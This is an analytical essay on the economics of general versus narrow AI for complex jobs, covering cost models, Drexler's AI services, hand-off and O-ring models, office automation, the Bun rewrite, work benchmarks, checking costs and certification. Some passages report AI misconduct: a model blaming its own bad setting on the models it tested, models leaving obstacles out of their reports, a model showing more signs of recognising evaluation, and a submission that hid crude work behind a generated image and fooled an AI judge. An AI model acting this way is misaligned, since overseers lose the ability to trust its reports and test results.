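Failed attempts also cost money. If an attempt costs p and succeeds with probability q, a completed case costs p/q on average, assuming that someone can recognise failures and that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. In the StructureClaw tests of structural engineering, added guidance and checks raised the success rate from 22% to 82.9%. At a dollar per attempt, that would reduce the cost of a correct analysis from about $4.55 to $1.21. Spending on adaptation can therefore lower the cost per case, which the simple model treats as fixed.

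An *agent* is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls on other software. Running costs matter more for agents because one task can require dozens of calls to the model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA Research, argues that most of those calls don't need a large general model because they are for narrow, repetitive work, such as extracting a date from an email or producing a command in a fixed format. According to the paper, running a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training) costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

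The paper also describes how a firm could switch from a large model to cheaper small ones. The firm would record the large model's instructions and answers for each kind of call, then use the successful ones to train a small model to take over that kind of call. Training each small model takes only a few hours of processor time.

The main objection to using small models, which the paper discusses, is that large models of the same generation understand language better, which may help even on narrow tasks. A firm can reduce this disadvantage by sending difficult cases to a large model. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and large ones as a fallback.

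The saving depends on how often the fallback is necessary. If the small model costs one unit per call, the large one costs 20, and the small model passes on a fraction *e* of its calls, the average cost is

1 + 20e

If a small model costs 1 unit per call and a large model costs 20, a system can save money by trying the small model first and passing only difficult calls to the large one. When it passes on a fifth of its calls, the average cost is 5 units, a quarter of the cost of using the large model every time. The saving disappears only when it passes on 95%. This assumes the system can tell which calls are difficult, but a small model that is confident in a wrong answer won't pass the call on.

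Some small models are specialists, such as one a firm has trained to extract dates, but many can do a wide range of tasks moderately well. The NVIDIA paper reports that the SmolLM2 models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. If moderately general models keep getting cheaper, specialists will lose some of their advantage. In the earlier example, if the price of the general system fell from $0.05 to $0.005 per case, the program would need 47.5 million cases to break even instead of 3.9 million.

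Still, many firms won't pay for capability they can't use. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, an informal forum post, points out that most companies with data scientists use simple models, because a competent data scientist doesn't choose a sophisticated one unnecessarily. Barnett similarly expected companies to compress a general model after adapting it, at least for tasks such as translation. He thought a chief executive's job might be an exception, because it could benefit from so much generality that compressing the model would lose more than it saved.

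### When nobody knows which tasks will come up

Garfinkel has suggested that general systems are more attractive when the buyer doesn't know what the task will be or roughly how many cases to expect. If it takes time or money to build a narrow system, find a suitable existing one or switch between narrow systems, it may be more efficient to keep one system that can handle whatever arises.

The cost model can include this. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a task will ever come up, and that a program would have to be ready beforehand. The firm pays $200,000 for the program whether or not it turns out to be useful, but pays to adapt the general system only if the task arrives. The expected costs are equal when

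200,000 + 0.1 × 0.001n = 0.1 × (10,000 + 0.05n)

which gives about 41 million cases, more than ten times the original break-even point. A police force faces this problem constantly. Many kinds of call are unlikely to come up in any given month, and when one does, the caller can't wait for somebody to write a program.

In economic terms, the strongest part of the argument from complex jobs is that a general system avoids the expense of writing rules for rare cases in advance. Even if people could write a rule for every kind of case, the rarest ones would hardly be worth the effort.

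The advantage depends on narrow systems being slow and expensive to build, which may change. Garfinkel notes that a defender of Drexler's view could reply that AI will eventually be very good at producing narrow systems on demand, though he wasn't sure whether that was convincing in the long run. The reply is at least plausible for hand-specified programs, since general models already write a lot of software. If a general model helped cut the cost of the $200,000 program to $20,000, the program would break even with the adapted general system at about 204,000 cases instead of 3.9 million. Below $10,000, it would be cheaper from the first case. Firms might then buy general AI mainly to write and maintain narrow programs, and use it directly only for cases those programs don't cover.

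## Dividing a job among narrow systems

If AI makes narrow programs cheap enough to build on demand, a large collection of them might do a whole job that none of them could do alone. That would undermine step 4 of the argument, which holds that anything that does a whole complex job must be generally intelligent. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has described how such a collection could grow until it covered nearly every task.

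### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggests thinking of AI as a set of services instead of a mind. A service performs a task for someone, as a translation program does. Developing a new service is also a task, so AI services can increasingly do that too. Some would interpret a request and ask for clarification, while others would propose a design, build and test the new service, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services".

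Suppose residents start calling the police about delivery robots that block the pavement, and the force has no system for these calls. When someone requests one, an existing service has them specify what counts as blocking, another builds a small program that sorts the calls and notifies the robots' owner, and a third tests the program on recordings of past calls. The force can now handle these calls, although none of the systems involved could do police work in general.

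Drexler therefore treats general intelligence as a property of the whole collection of systems, including the process that adds to it. He also separates learning from competence. A translation program can work well without learning from the documents it translates, because its developers trained it beforehand. The two seem to go together in people because someone such as a police officer learns while she works.

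His main concern is safety, since a system with a limited task is easier to control. But he also claims that employers would have little reason to buy one system that does everything if a collection of services did each task as well. Not every service has to be narrow, and even a translation program may need broad knowledge of the world.

Development takes time, and even an hour would be too long for the officer at the shop. The collection would already have to contain something that could respond sensibly to an unfamiliar call, or at least keep people safe until help arrived.

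### Tasks that don't come apart

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) accepts much of this after several conversations with Drexler. He expects AI services to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly all of them. But he doubts that a collection of services could compete with a single system in the long run.

One of his reasons is that many tasks don't divide cleanly. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind to write his comments, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. The call to the shop is hard to divide for the same reason. An officer's sense that one person is afraid affects where she stands, whom she speaks to first and what she asks, and the answers then change her sense of the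 situation. Separate services for detecting fear and asking questions would have to exchange almost all their information.

Ngo also thinks people aren't good at choosing the divisions. Developers can instead train a system *end to end*, which means adjusting the whole system to produce the right final output and letting any internal structure emerge from training. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought this had already worked better than designed structure in image recognition and language. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing, but he expected a single system to outperform them at most tasks later. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes both critics at length.

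Automated driving has moved only partly in the direction Shah expected. Waymo's EMMA plans a path directly from camera images, but it is a research model, and the cars that carry passengers still use separate components.

Ngo also objects that separate services would duplicate abilities. If hundreds of services all need to read English and know what a shop is, it is probably more efficient to put those abilities into one system. Barnett expected developers to train a shared foundation model for the same reason. A system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would also avoid the need to retrain each service.

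Even with a service for every task, something has to decide which services a situation needs and in what order. Ngo thinks combining them well in new situations would require a broad understanding of the world. If he is right, a weaker form of step 4 still holds, because the job would need general intelligence to choose and combine the services, though narrow systems could do the rest.

### Make or buy

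The economist Robin Hanson compares this dispute to an older one about firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant companies, and most economists now think they were wrong. One explanation of firm size is the choice between making something and buying it. A car manufacturer, for example, can make its own seats or order them from a supplier. Hanson says making is usually better when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

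He expects similar forces to limit the size of AI systems. He says people new to software tend to overestimate how easy it is to build a large system without much internal structure. The best machine-learning systems of 2019 already had a lot of structure, and he expects broader ones to need more.

This is a reasonable objection to using one system for everything, but it helps Drexler less in the hardest cases. By Hanson's criteria, reading number plates is easy to buy separately, because the police can specify the result exactly and the work hardly depends on anything else. The call to the shop is hard to specify and depends heavily on the rest of the work, so it probably belongs inside one system, or with one person.

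The comparison with firms may also exaggerate the cost of making a system broad. A company can't copy a lawyer's training into an accountant, but it can run as many copies of a trained model as it can afford, all with the same range of skills. Each copy still needs the details of its particular case, and a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

Drexler returned to his proposal after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he acknowledged that language models had shown that a single technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write programs. He thought this significantly weakened his argument that combining so many functions in one system would be too complicated, though it didn't decisively refute it. But he also argued that generality makes specialisation easier, and pointed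 out that people still adapt the models to particular roles with prompts and further training, which makes them cheaper and more reliable.

So Ngo and Shah were largely right about how developers would build AI, at least for language, but Drexler's account still describes much of how people use AI.

### A market without a manager

Ngo assumes that combining services requires one system to manage the others. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the manager with a market among AI agents. Each agent had a fixed bid, a condition for when it could act, and instructions that limited it to part of the work, such as planning a solution or using one of four research tools.

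At each step, the highest bidder among the eligible agents acted and paid its bid to the agent that had acted just before it. The last agent to act collected the reward for a correct answer. An agent therefore made money if other agents would pay to continue from where it left the problem. The software deleted agents that went bankrupt and made modified copies of rich ones.

On questions about companies' financial filings, the market's success rate started at 45%, the same as a single agent with all four tools, and rose to 60% after 30 training tasks. In mathematics, one unrestricted model scored 51.9%. The market's best run beat that with 57.0%, but its average was only 43.9%.

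The result somewhat supports the idea that local rules can coordinate specialists. But Qi and colleagues ran all the agents in each market on the same general model and varied only their instructions. The experiment therefore tested a division of roles within general AI, which is closer to Drexler's later picture than to a collection of systems that can each do only one thing.

### What a hand-off costs

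Dividing a job adds costs even when each part is done well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a professor wiping the board. The university pays a professor's salary for those minutes, although almost anyone could do the wiping. Bringing in a lower-paid person would still cost more, because the lecture would have to stop while the professor found that person and explained what to do.

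In their model, the cost of one person's job is

(total skill the job requires) × (time for its tasks + time for the hand-off)

Each task in a job can be drawn as a rectangle whose height is the skill it requires, measured by the pay that skill commands, and whose width is the time it takes. The cost of the job is then the area of a larger rectangle, whose height is the sum of the tasks' heights and whose width is the sum of their widths. The area outside the individual tasks represents skill that the employer pays for while the worker is doing something else.

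For example, suppose a job has three tasks:

| Task | Skill | Time | Time to hand over afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | none |

If one worker does tasks 1 and 2 and another does task 3, the first costs (3 + 1) × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 14 and the second costs 2 × 2 = 4, for a total of 18. The employer has four ways to divide the work:

| Division | Cost if hand-offs are free | Cost with hand-offs |
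|---|---|---|
| Three workers | 9 | 18.5 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together, task 3 separate | 16 | 18 |
| Task 1 separate, tasks 2 and 3 together | 15 | 24 |
| One worker | 30 | 30 |

Complete specialisation is easily the cheapest option when hand-offs are free. Hand-offs double its cost, making it slightly cheaper to combine the first two tasks. If the first hand-off took 2.75 units of time instead of 3, three separate workers would again be cheapest, at 17.75. The best division can therefore depend on small differences in how long hand-offs take.

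Demirer and colleagues designed this model for human workers, but AI systems involve a similar trade-off. Splitting work among small, cheap ones saves money on each task, but somebody has to decide what information passes between them. If one system transcribes the argument in the shop and another advises the officer, the second may receive only the words and miss a frightened tone of voice. It can't request information about the tone if nothing in the transcript hints at it.

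AI could make people's jobs narrower or broader. It can make hand-offs easier by summarising what one worker did for the next, which favours narrower jobs. But it can also reduce the skill each task requires, so an employer wastes less money when one person does a wide range of tasks. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger.

### Chains of steps

The same study considers what happens when AI does several neighbouring steps and a person checks only the final result. Suppose a job has three steps, with these times in minutes:

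| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the employer treats each step separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2, and AI should do step 3. Allowing for repeated attempts at step 3, this takes an average of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, it succeeds only 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 26% of the time, but each attempt takes only four minutes to check, so the expected time is 4/0.2565 = 15.6 minutes.

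It is therefore worth giving step 2 to AI even though a person is better at it, because stopping for a person would break the chain. This weakens Langlois's case for leaving people the work in which they have a comparative advantage. The order of the steps also matters, because two steps that AI does fairly well may be worth automating when they are next to each other, but not when a person has to do something in between.

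The example generously assumes that the check always catches a mistake, that the AI can keep trying until it succeeds, and that checking three steps takes no longer than checking the last one. If checking the whole chain took a little over nine minutes instead of four, the separate arrangement would be quicker. Checking the final result might also miss an error in step 2, for example if the engineer's software produced a neat report on a beam with the wrong supports.

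There is some evidence that firms and workers already use AI for chains of steps. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of tasks with data on what people asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. The steps people gave to AI tended to be next to each other, and similar steps were more likely to go to AI when their neighbours did. But in one of the two datasets, a language model supplied the order of the tasks. In the other, practitioners had recorded the order, and AI did only about 4% of the steps.

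Chains of tasks probably favour general systems, because one model can carry information from step to step without anyone designing an interface. But a series of narrow programs can also handle a chain if each produces exactly what the next one needs. Ordinary payroll software works roughly this way.

### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer published a well-known model of such work in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In this kind of production, one bad part can ruin everything. If a job has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *q*, the whole job succeeds with probability

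qⁿ

If a job depends on all ten of its steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the job succeeds only about 35% of the time.

Hand-offs count as steps too, since information can go missing at each one. Ten specialists and nine hand-offs, each 99% reliable, would complete the job 83% of the time. A single system with no hand-offs that did each of the ten steps with 98% reliability would complete it 82% of the time. Hand-offs can therefore almost cancel out the specialists' advantage at each step.

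These figures assume that failures are independent. If every failure instead had the same cause, such as misunderstanding the original request, the ten steps would succeed or fail together, and a job made of steps that are each 90% reliable would itself be 90% reliable. In this example, the reliability of real work would usually be between 35% and 90%. A general system that does all the steps may be nearer the upper end, because one misunderstanding can affect everything it does. But that also makes the mistake harder to notice, since the later steps will be consistent with the earlier ones.

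The formula also leaves out the chance to retry failed steps. For long jobs, better checking can be as valuable as more reliable systems. If someone notices every failure and the system gets one more independent try, a step with 90% reliability succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole job succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%. If checks catch only half of the failures, the whole job succeeds about 57% of the time.

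Retrying helps only if the second attempt can turn out differently. A fixed program that misreads an unusual form will normally misread it the same way every time, so a person or a more flexible system has to take over.

### AI agents compared with office scripts

Many offices use a narrow system called *robotic process automation*, in which a script clicks and types in other software as a clerk would. A general AI agent can do similar work from instructions in ordinary language, so the two can be compared directly.

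*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared scripts with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. One task was to watch a fictional share price and report when it fell below $70. Another was to copy details from four invoices into a file. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) used a real job, collecting breast-scan reports for a Brazilian doctor from a laboratory's website. Its agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model.

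| Task | Script's success | Agent's success | Script's time | Agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price (Průcha and colleagues) | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs | 54 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Invoices (Průcha and colleagues) | 10 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs | 20 seconds | 203 seconds |
| Scan reports (Schulz and colleagues) | 98.9% of decisions | 96.5% of decisions | 16 seconds per patient | 207 seconds per patient |

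The scripts were faster and at least as reliable on every task, although ten runs are too few to establish a difference in reliability. For the scan reports, the script cost 3 cents per report and the agent 18.7 cents. The agent was also less consistent, missing five of the 71 reports in the first round and none when it repeated the work a week later.

Průcha and colleagues also used a web form whose boxes moved after every entry, which should have suited the agent. The agent found the right boxes but froze before finishing its only run, while the script succeeded in all ten of its runs. A script can handle moving boxes by, for example, finding each one by its label.

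The agent's advantage was its quick setup. Instructing it to process the invoices took about 15 minutes, while writing the script took about four hours, including learning the text-recognition software and fixing a mistake. If a developer costs $60 an hour, the script costs about $225 more to set up. Each run of the agent cost 28 cents, or about 47 cents per successful run at a 60% success rate. The script would therefore repay its extra cost after about 480 successful runs, or nearly two years if the office does the task once every working day. These times come from one developer, but they support Průcha and colleagues' conclusion that agents may suit small, infrequent tasks.

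Changes to the software would also favour the agent. Schulz and colleagues couldn't test whether it would adapt better than the script, because the laboratory's website stayed the same throughout their study. Suppose a redesign meant four hours of repairs to the script, at the same $60 an hour. The script saves 15.7 cents per report, so it would need to collect about 1,530 reports before the next redesign to cover the repair. A large hospital might easily collect that many, but one doctor's practice might not.

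Agents already look cheap compared with people. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) estimates that people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents based on two models that are now old cost $0.94 and $2.39. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. The costs therefore follow the order assumed in the earlier cost model, with a script cheapest per case, then a general system, then a person.

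Firms often combine the methods. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2025) reports that 30–50% of firms' first office-script projects fail, and that scripts suit repetitive tasks better than whole processes. Vendors have responded by adding AI to the scripts. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes established automation platforms that now let users add a language-model agent as one step in a workflow, for example to draft a reply or send a message to the right member of staff.

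Similarly, *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) found that most of the business systems it observed kept a fixed order of steps and used AI to fill in some of them. It recommends the least autonomy that reliably gets the work done. Even the agent that collected scan reports had instructions not to extract them itself and had to call a fixed program instead.

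### General systems that write narrow programs

A general system can also write the script. Schulz and colleagues describe work by Posedaru and colleagues, who had a language model examine a web page and write a small program to collect data from it. The program could then run on its own, with no language model to pay for each time. If the page changed, the model could presumably write a new one.

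General AI can write the explicit rules that a task-specific program follows, which undercuts the contrast between the two. If a firm bought general AI mainly to write and repair such programs, it would favour general AI as measured by spending, but task-specific automation as measured by the number of cases each handles.

A large example is the rewrite of Bun, a popular program that runs JavaScript software. Bun had frequent memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which can detect many such errors before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines by hand. In May 2026, copies of Claude rewrote it in 11 days under his supervision.

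Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. Another step applied the corrections. The reviewers caught errors in plausible-looking code that had compiled, including one that would have released the same memory twice.

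Sumner still spent most of the 11 days reading the output and adjusting the process. Soon after the start, some copies ran commands that interfered with one another's files, and he had to change their instructions. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of it worked at first. Fixing roughly 1,600 errors that stopped it from compiling took another 12 hours.

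The new version went into use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the installed version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the rewritten Bun was running on millions of devices. Use on that scale is better evidence that the port works than a demonstration would be, but it doesn't show how many new errors the port introduced.

Sumner also isn't neutral, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. More importantly, the task was unusually easy to specify. People had already written the program once, and the aim was to copy its behaviour with as few changes as possible. A test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in could check whether the copy worked, using about a million checks.

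The port is therefore strong evidence that AI can cheaply translate and repair rules when a correct version already exists, but much weaker evidence that it can discover rules nobody has managed to write down. A police force that wanted a program for handling calls to shops would have no old program to copy, and its officers might disagree about which responses should pass the tests.

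## Errors, supervision and the case for staying narrow

Sumner could check the rewritten Bun against about a million automated tests. Most jobs have nothing like that, so a person has to judge whether the finished work is good enough. Several research groups now test AI the same way, by giving general systems work that somebody once paid for, or work modelled on it, and having people who know the trade judge the results.

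### Tests built from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks, with products such as legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the AI succeeds if they rate its version at least as good. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that the best models succeeded on about half of the public tasks at launch. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

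The same model did far worse on whole projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced a test built from 240 jobs that freelancers had already completed. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the AI gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the freelancer delivered, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the two versions, and the AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

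At launch, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

GPT-5.5's two scores are compatible because the tests involve different kinds of work. A GDPval task includes all the information needed and usually produces a single document. A freelance project may require several files that are consistent with one another, and many of the projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text. Neat layouts may also have helped the models on GDPval. The Decoder suggests that they influenced the experts, noting that Claude Opus 4.1 beat or matched professionals on 48% of slide presentations but only 14% of plain-text tasks.

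Neither test covers much of a job like policing. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes a police task from GDPval, which is to write a report to a police chief about buying new rifles. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work and any project that requires talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that tasks in tests like these are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital profession.

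Newer tests make the AI find its own information. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released one called GDPx in November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes an assignment in which a fund is buying a snack company and the AI has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 12%, at an average cost of $51.41 per task, according to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*. Some fields give partial credit and others don't, so 12% isn't quite the share of assignments it completed.

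Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard.

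Epoch's test probably understates what AI can do at Epoch, because dropping tasks that AI has mastered leaves only the ones it still fails. The researchers removed a chart-drawing task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

General AI can be valuable to researchers even when it is far from replacing them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March 2026, though OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks they hand over. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs the models. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give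 up for three months to keep the agents, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing.

### How long a task can be

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

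The time horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. Most employers would find even 80% too low for work that nobody checks.

Horizons have since grown quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours with its current tasks. The estimates also depend on how METR fits the curve, and a correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

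METR also warns against reading a horizon as the length of time a model can work alone, or as a claim about every job. Its tasks are mostly software work with a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on freelance projects, but it didn't fit because success didn't fall as projects got longer. Current models could finish in minutes some artwork that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. In a job with a long tail of unusual cases, a case's unfamiliarity may matter more than its length, and an unfamiliar case such as the call to the shop might take only twenty minutes.

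Consistency is a related problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that its newest model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would mean about 91% accuracy per attempt. More likely, the model gets some questions right nearly every time and is unreliable on others, and an employer would want to know which questions are unreliable.

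### What an error costs

The earlier cost comparisons assumed that neither kind of system made mistakes. This example, with invented figures, allows for them. Suppose a program handles 84% of cases without error at negligible cost, as 100,000 rules might in a job with a very long tail. It passes the other 16% to a person, who charges $20 per case. The average cost across all cases is 0.16 × $20 = $3.20.

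A general system handles every case for $0.50 but gets 2% of them wrong. If an error costs L dollars, the average cost is

0.50 + 0.02L

If an error costs $50, this is $1.50, less than half the cost of the program and the person. If an error costs $300, it is $6.50, about twice their cost. The two arrangements cost the same when an error costs $135 (L = 2.70/0.02).

The general system is therefore suitable for sorting customer enquiries, where a mistake may require only an apology and a second email, but not for deciding whom to arrest, unless it makes far fewer mistakes. If its error rate fell to 0.5%, the break-even point would rise to $540, which is still far below the cost of a wrongful arrest.

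A firm could also use the program for the common cases and the general system for the other 16%. Whether that is a good idea depends on which cases the general system gets wrong. If its errors are spread evenly across all cases, few of them will be in that 16%. If they are all in that 16%, the general system gets one in eight of those cases wrong, and restricting it to them prevents no errors.

| Arrangement | Average cost if an error costs $50 | Average cost if an error costs $300 |
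|---|---|---|
| Program, with a person for the rest | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| General system for everything | $1.50 | $6.50 |
| Program, with the general system for the rest (errors spread evenly) | $0.24 | $1.04 |
| Program, with the general system for the rest (all errors in unusual cases) | $1.08 | $6.08 |

The last two rows describe systems with the same overall error rate, but at $300 per error one costs nearly six times as much as the other. A buyer who knows only that the general system is 98% accurate can't tell which row applies. Unusual cases are probably harder for AI as well as for people, so the bottom row may be more realistic.

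### The price of checking

People can catch some of these errors, but their time is expensive. In the example, even if checking caught every error, it would have to cost less than $2.70 per case, or the general system would cost more than the program and the person. At $30 an hour, $2.70 pays for a little over five minutes of checking, while doing the case from scratch takes 40 minutes and costs $20. A reviewer can spot a misspelt name in five minutes, but finding out whether a report left out a witness may take as long as writing the report.

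The same problem affects work that usually succeeds. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks at less than 1% of the cost. An employer still has to find the other 29.1%. If nobody does, whoever receives the work has to deal with it. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, in which 40% of 1,150 American workers said they had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month. The organisations estimated the lost productivity at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000.

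Using another AI as the reviewer would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until its acceptance rate on older models agreed with people's. When it judged GPT-5.5, which it hadn't seen before, it accepted 17.9% of the work, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a crude three-dimensional model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the model in the right program to discover this, and current AI is still poor at operating such programs.

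AI review still has some use. The same judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, and the researchers found that having a second agent criticise each draft improved the final work. Sumner's reviewers also caught real errors in Bun, but catching some errors doesn't show that none remain.

It is cheaper to have people review only the doubtful cases. Suppose the general system passes 5% of cases to a person at $20 each, and these include three quarters of the cases it would have got wrong. The average cost is then 0.50 + 1.00 + 0.005L, or $3.00 when an error costs $300, which is slightly less than the program and the person cost.

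This works only if the system reports when it has had trouble. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to describe their work without mentioning obstacles they met. OpenAI is investigating why. A model that gets better at the work can still become more expensive to supervise if its reports become less reliable.

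### Why narrow systems are easier to certify

A narrow program can be much easier to test. If a junction has eight signals, each either green or not, there are only 2^8 = 256 combinations. An engineer can list the dangerous ones and prove that the controller never produces them. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, developers connect each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A language model has no lines of code for a requirement such as "ask about storage before choosing the beam", so nobody can check it by reading the code.

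The evidence that a trained specialist system is reliable is statistical. If the system handles n randomly chosen cases without an error, a tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Those cases have to come from the work the system will do, and a tester can usually collect them for a system with one task.

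In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and decides, without a doctor, whether the patient needs a specialist. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The system is far from perfect, but a clinic that buys it knows how often to expect errors.

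An employer who wants a general system for 50 tasks may need 50 such trials, and may have to repeat them a few months later when the developer releases a new version. The employer also learns little about rare cases by testing on random ones. If a kind of case comes up once in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has about a three in four chance of not including it. Infobae also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently in a test, passing the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave at work.

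But certification covers only the tested conditions, and a narrow system may give no warning when it is used outside them. IDx-DR doesn't check for other eye diseases, so a patient with an eye tumour could be reassured by a result that is correct about diabetic retinopathy.

A hand-specified program can fail in the same way. The Patriot missile system made a tiny rounding error in calculating time, and the error grew for as long as the computer stayed on. Its designers expected it to run for a few hours at a time. In February 1991 a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been on for about 100 hours, and its clock was wrong by a third of a second. An incoming missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system looked in the wrong part of the sky and didn't fire. The missile killed 28 American soldiers.

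The $3.20 example therefore also favours the program, because it assumes that the program detects every case it can't handle. If it missed one in twenty of those cases and handled them wrongly, 0.8% of all cases would contain an error. At $300 per error, the average cost would rise to $5.44, not far below the general system's $6.50. A general system is more likely to detect an odd case because it can draw on information beyond its task. In the engineering tests it usually did, at least when researchers had planted the problem.

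### Systems that exceed their authority

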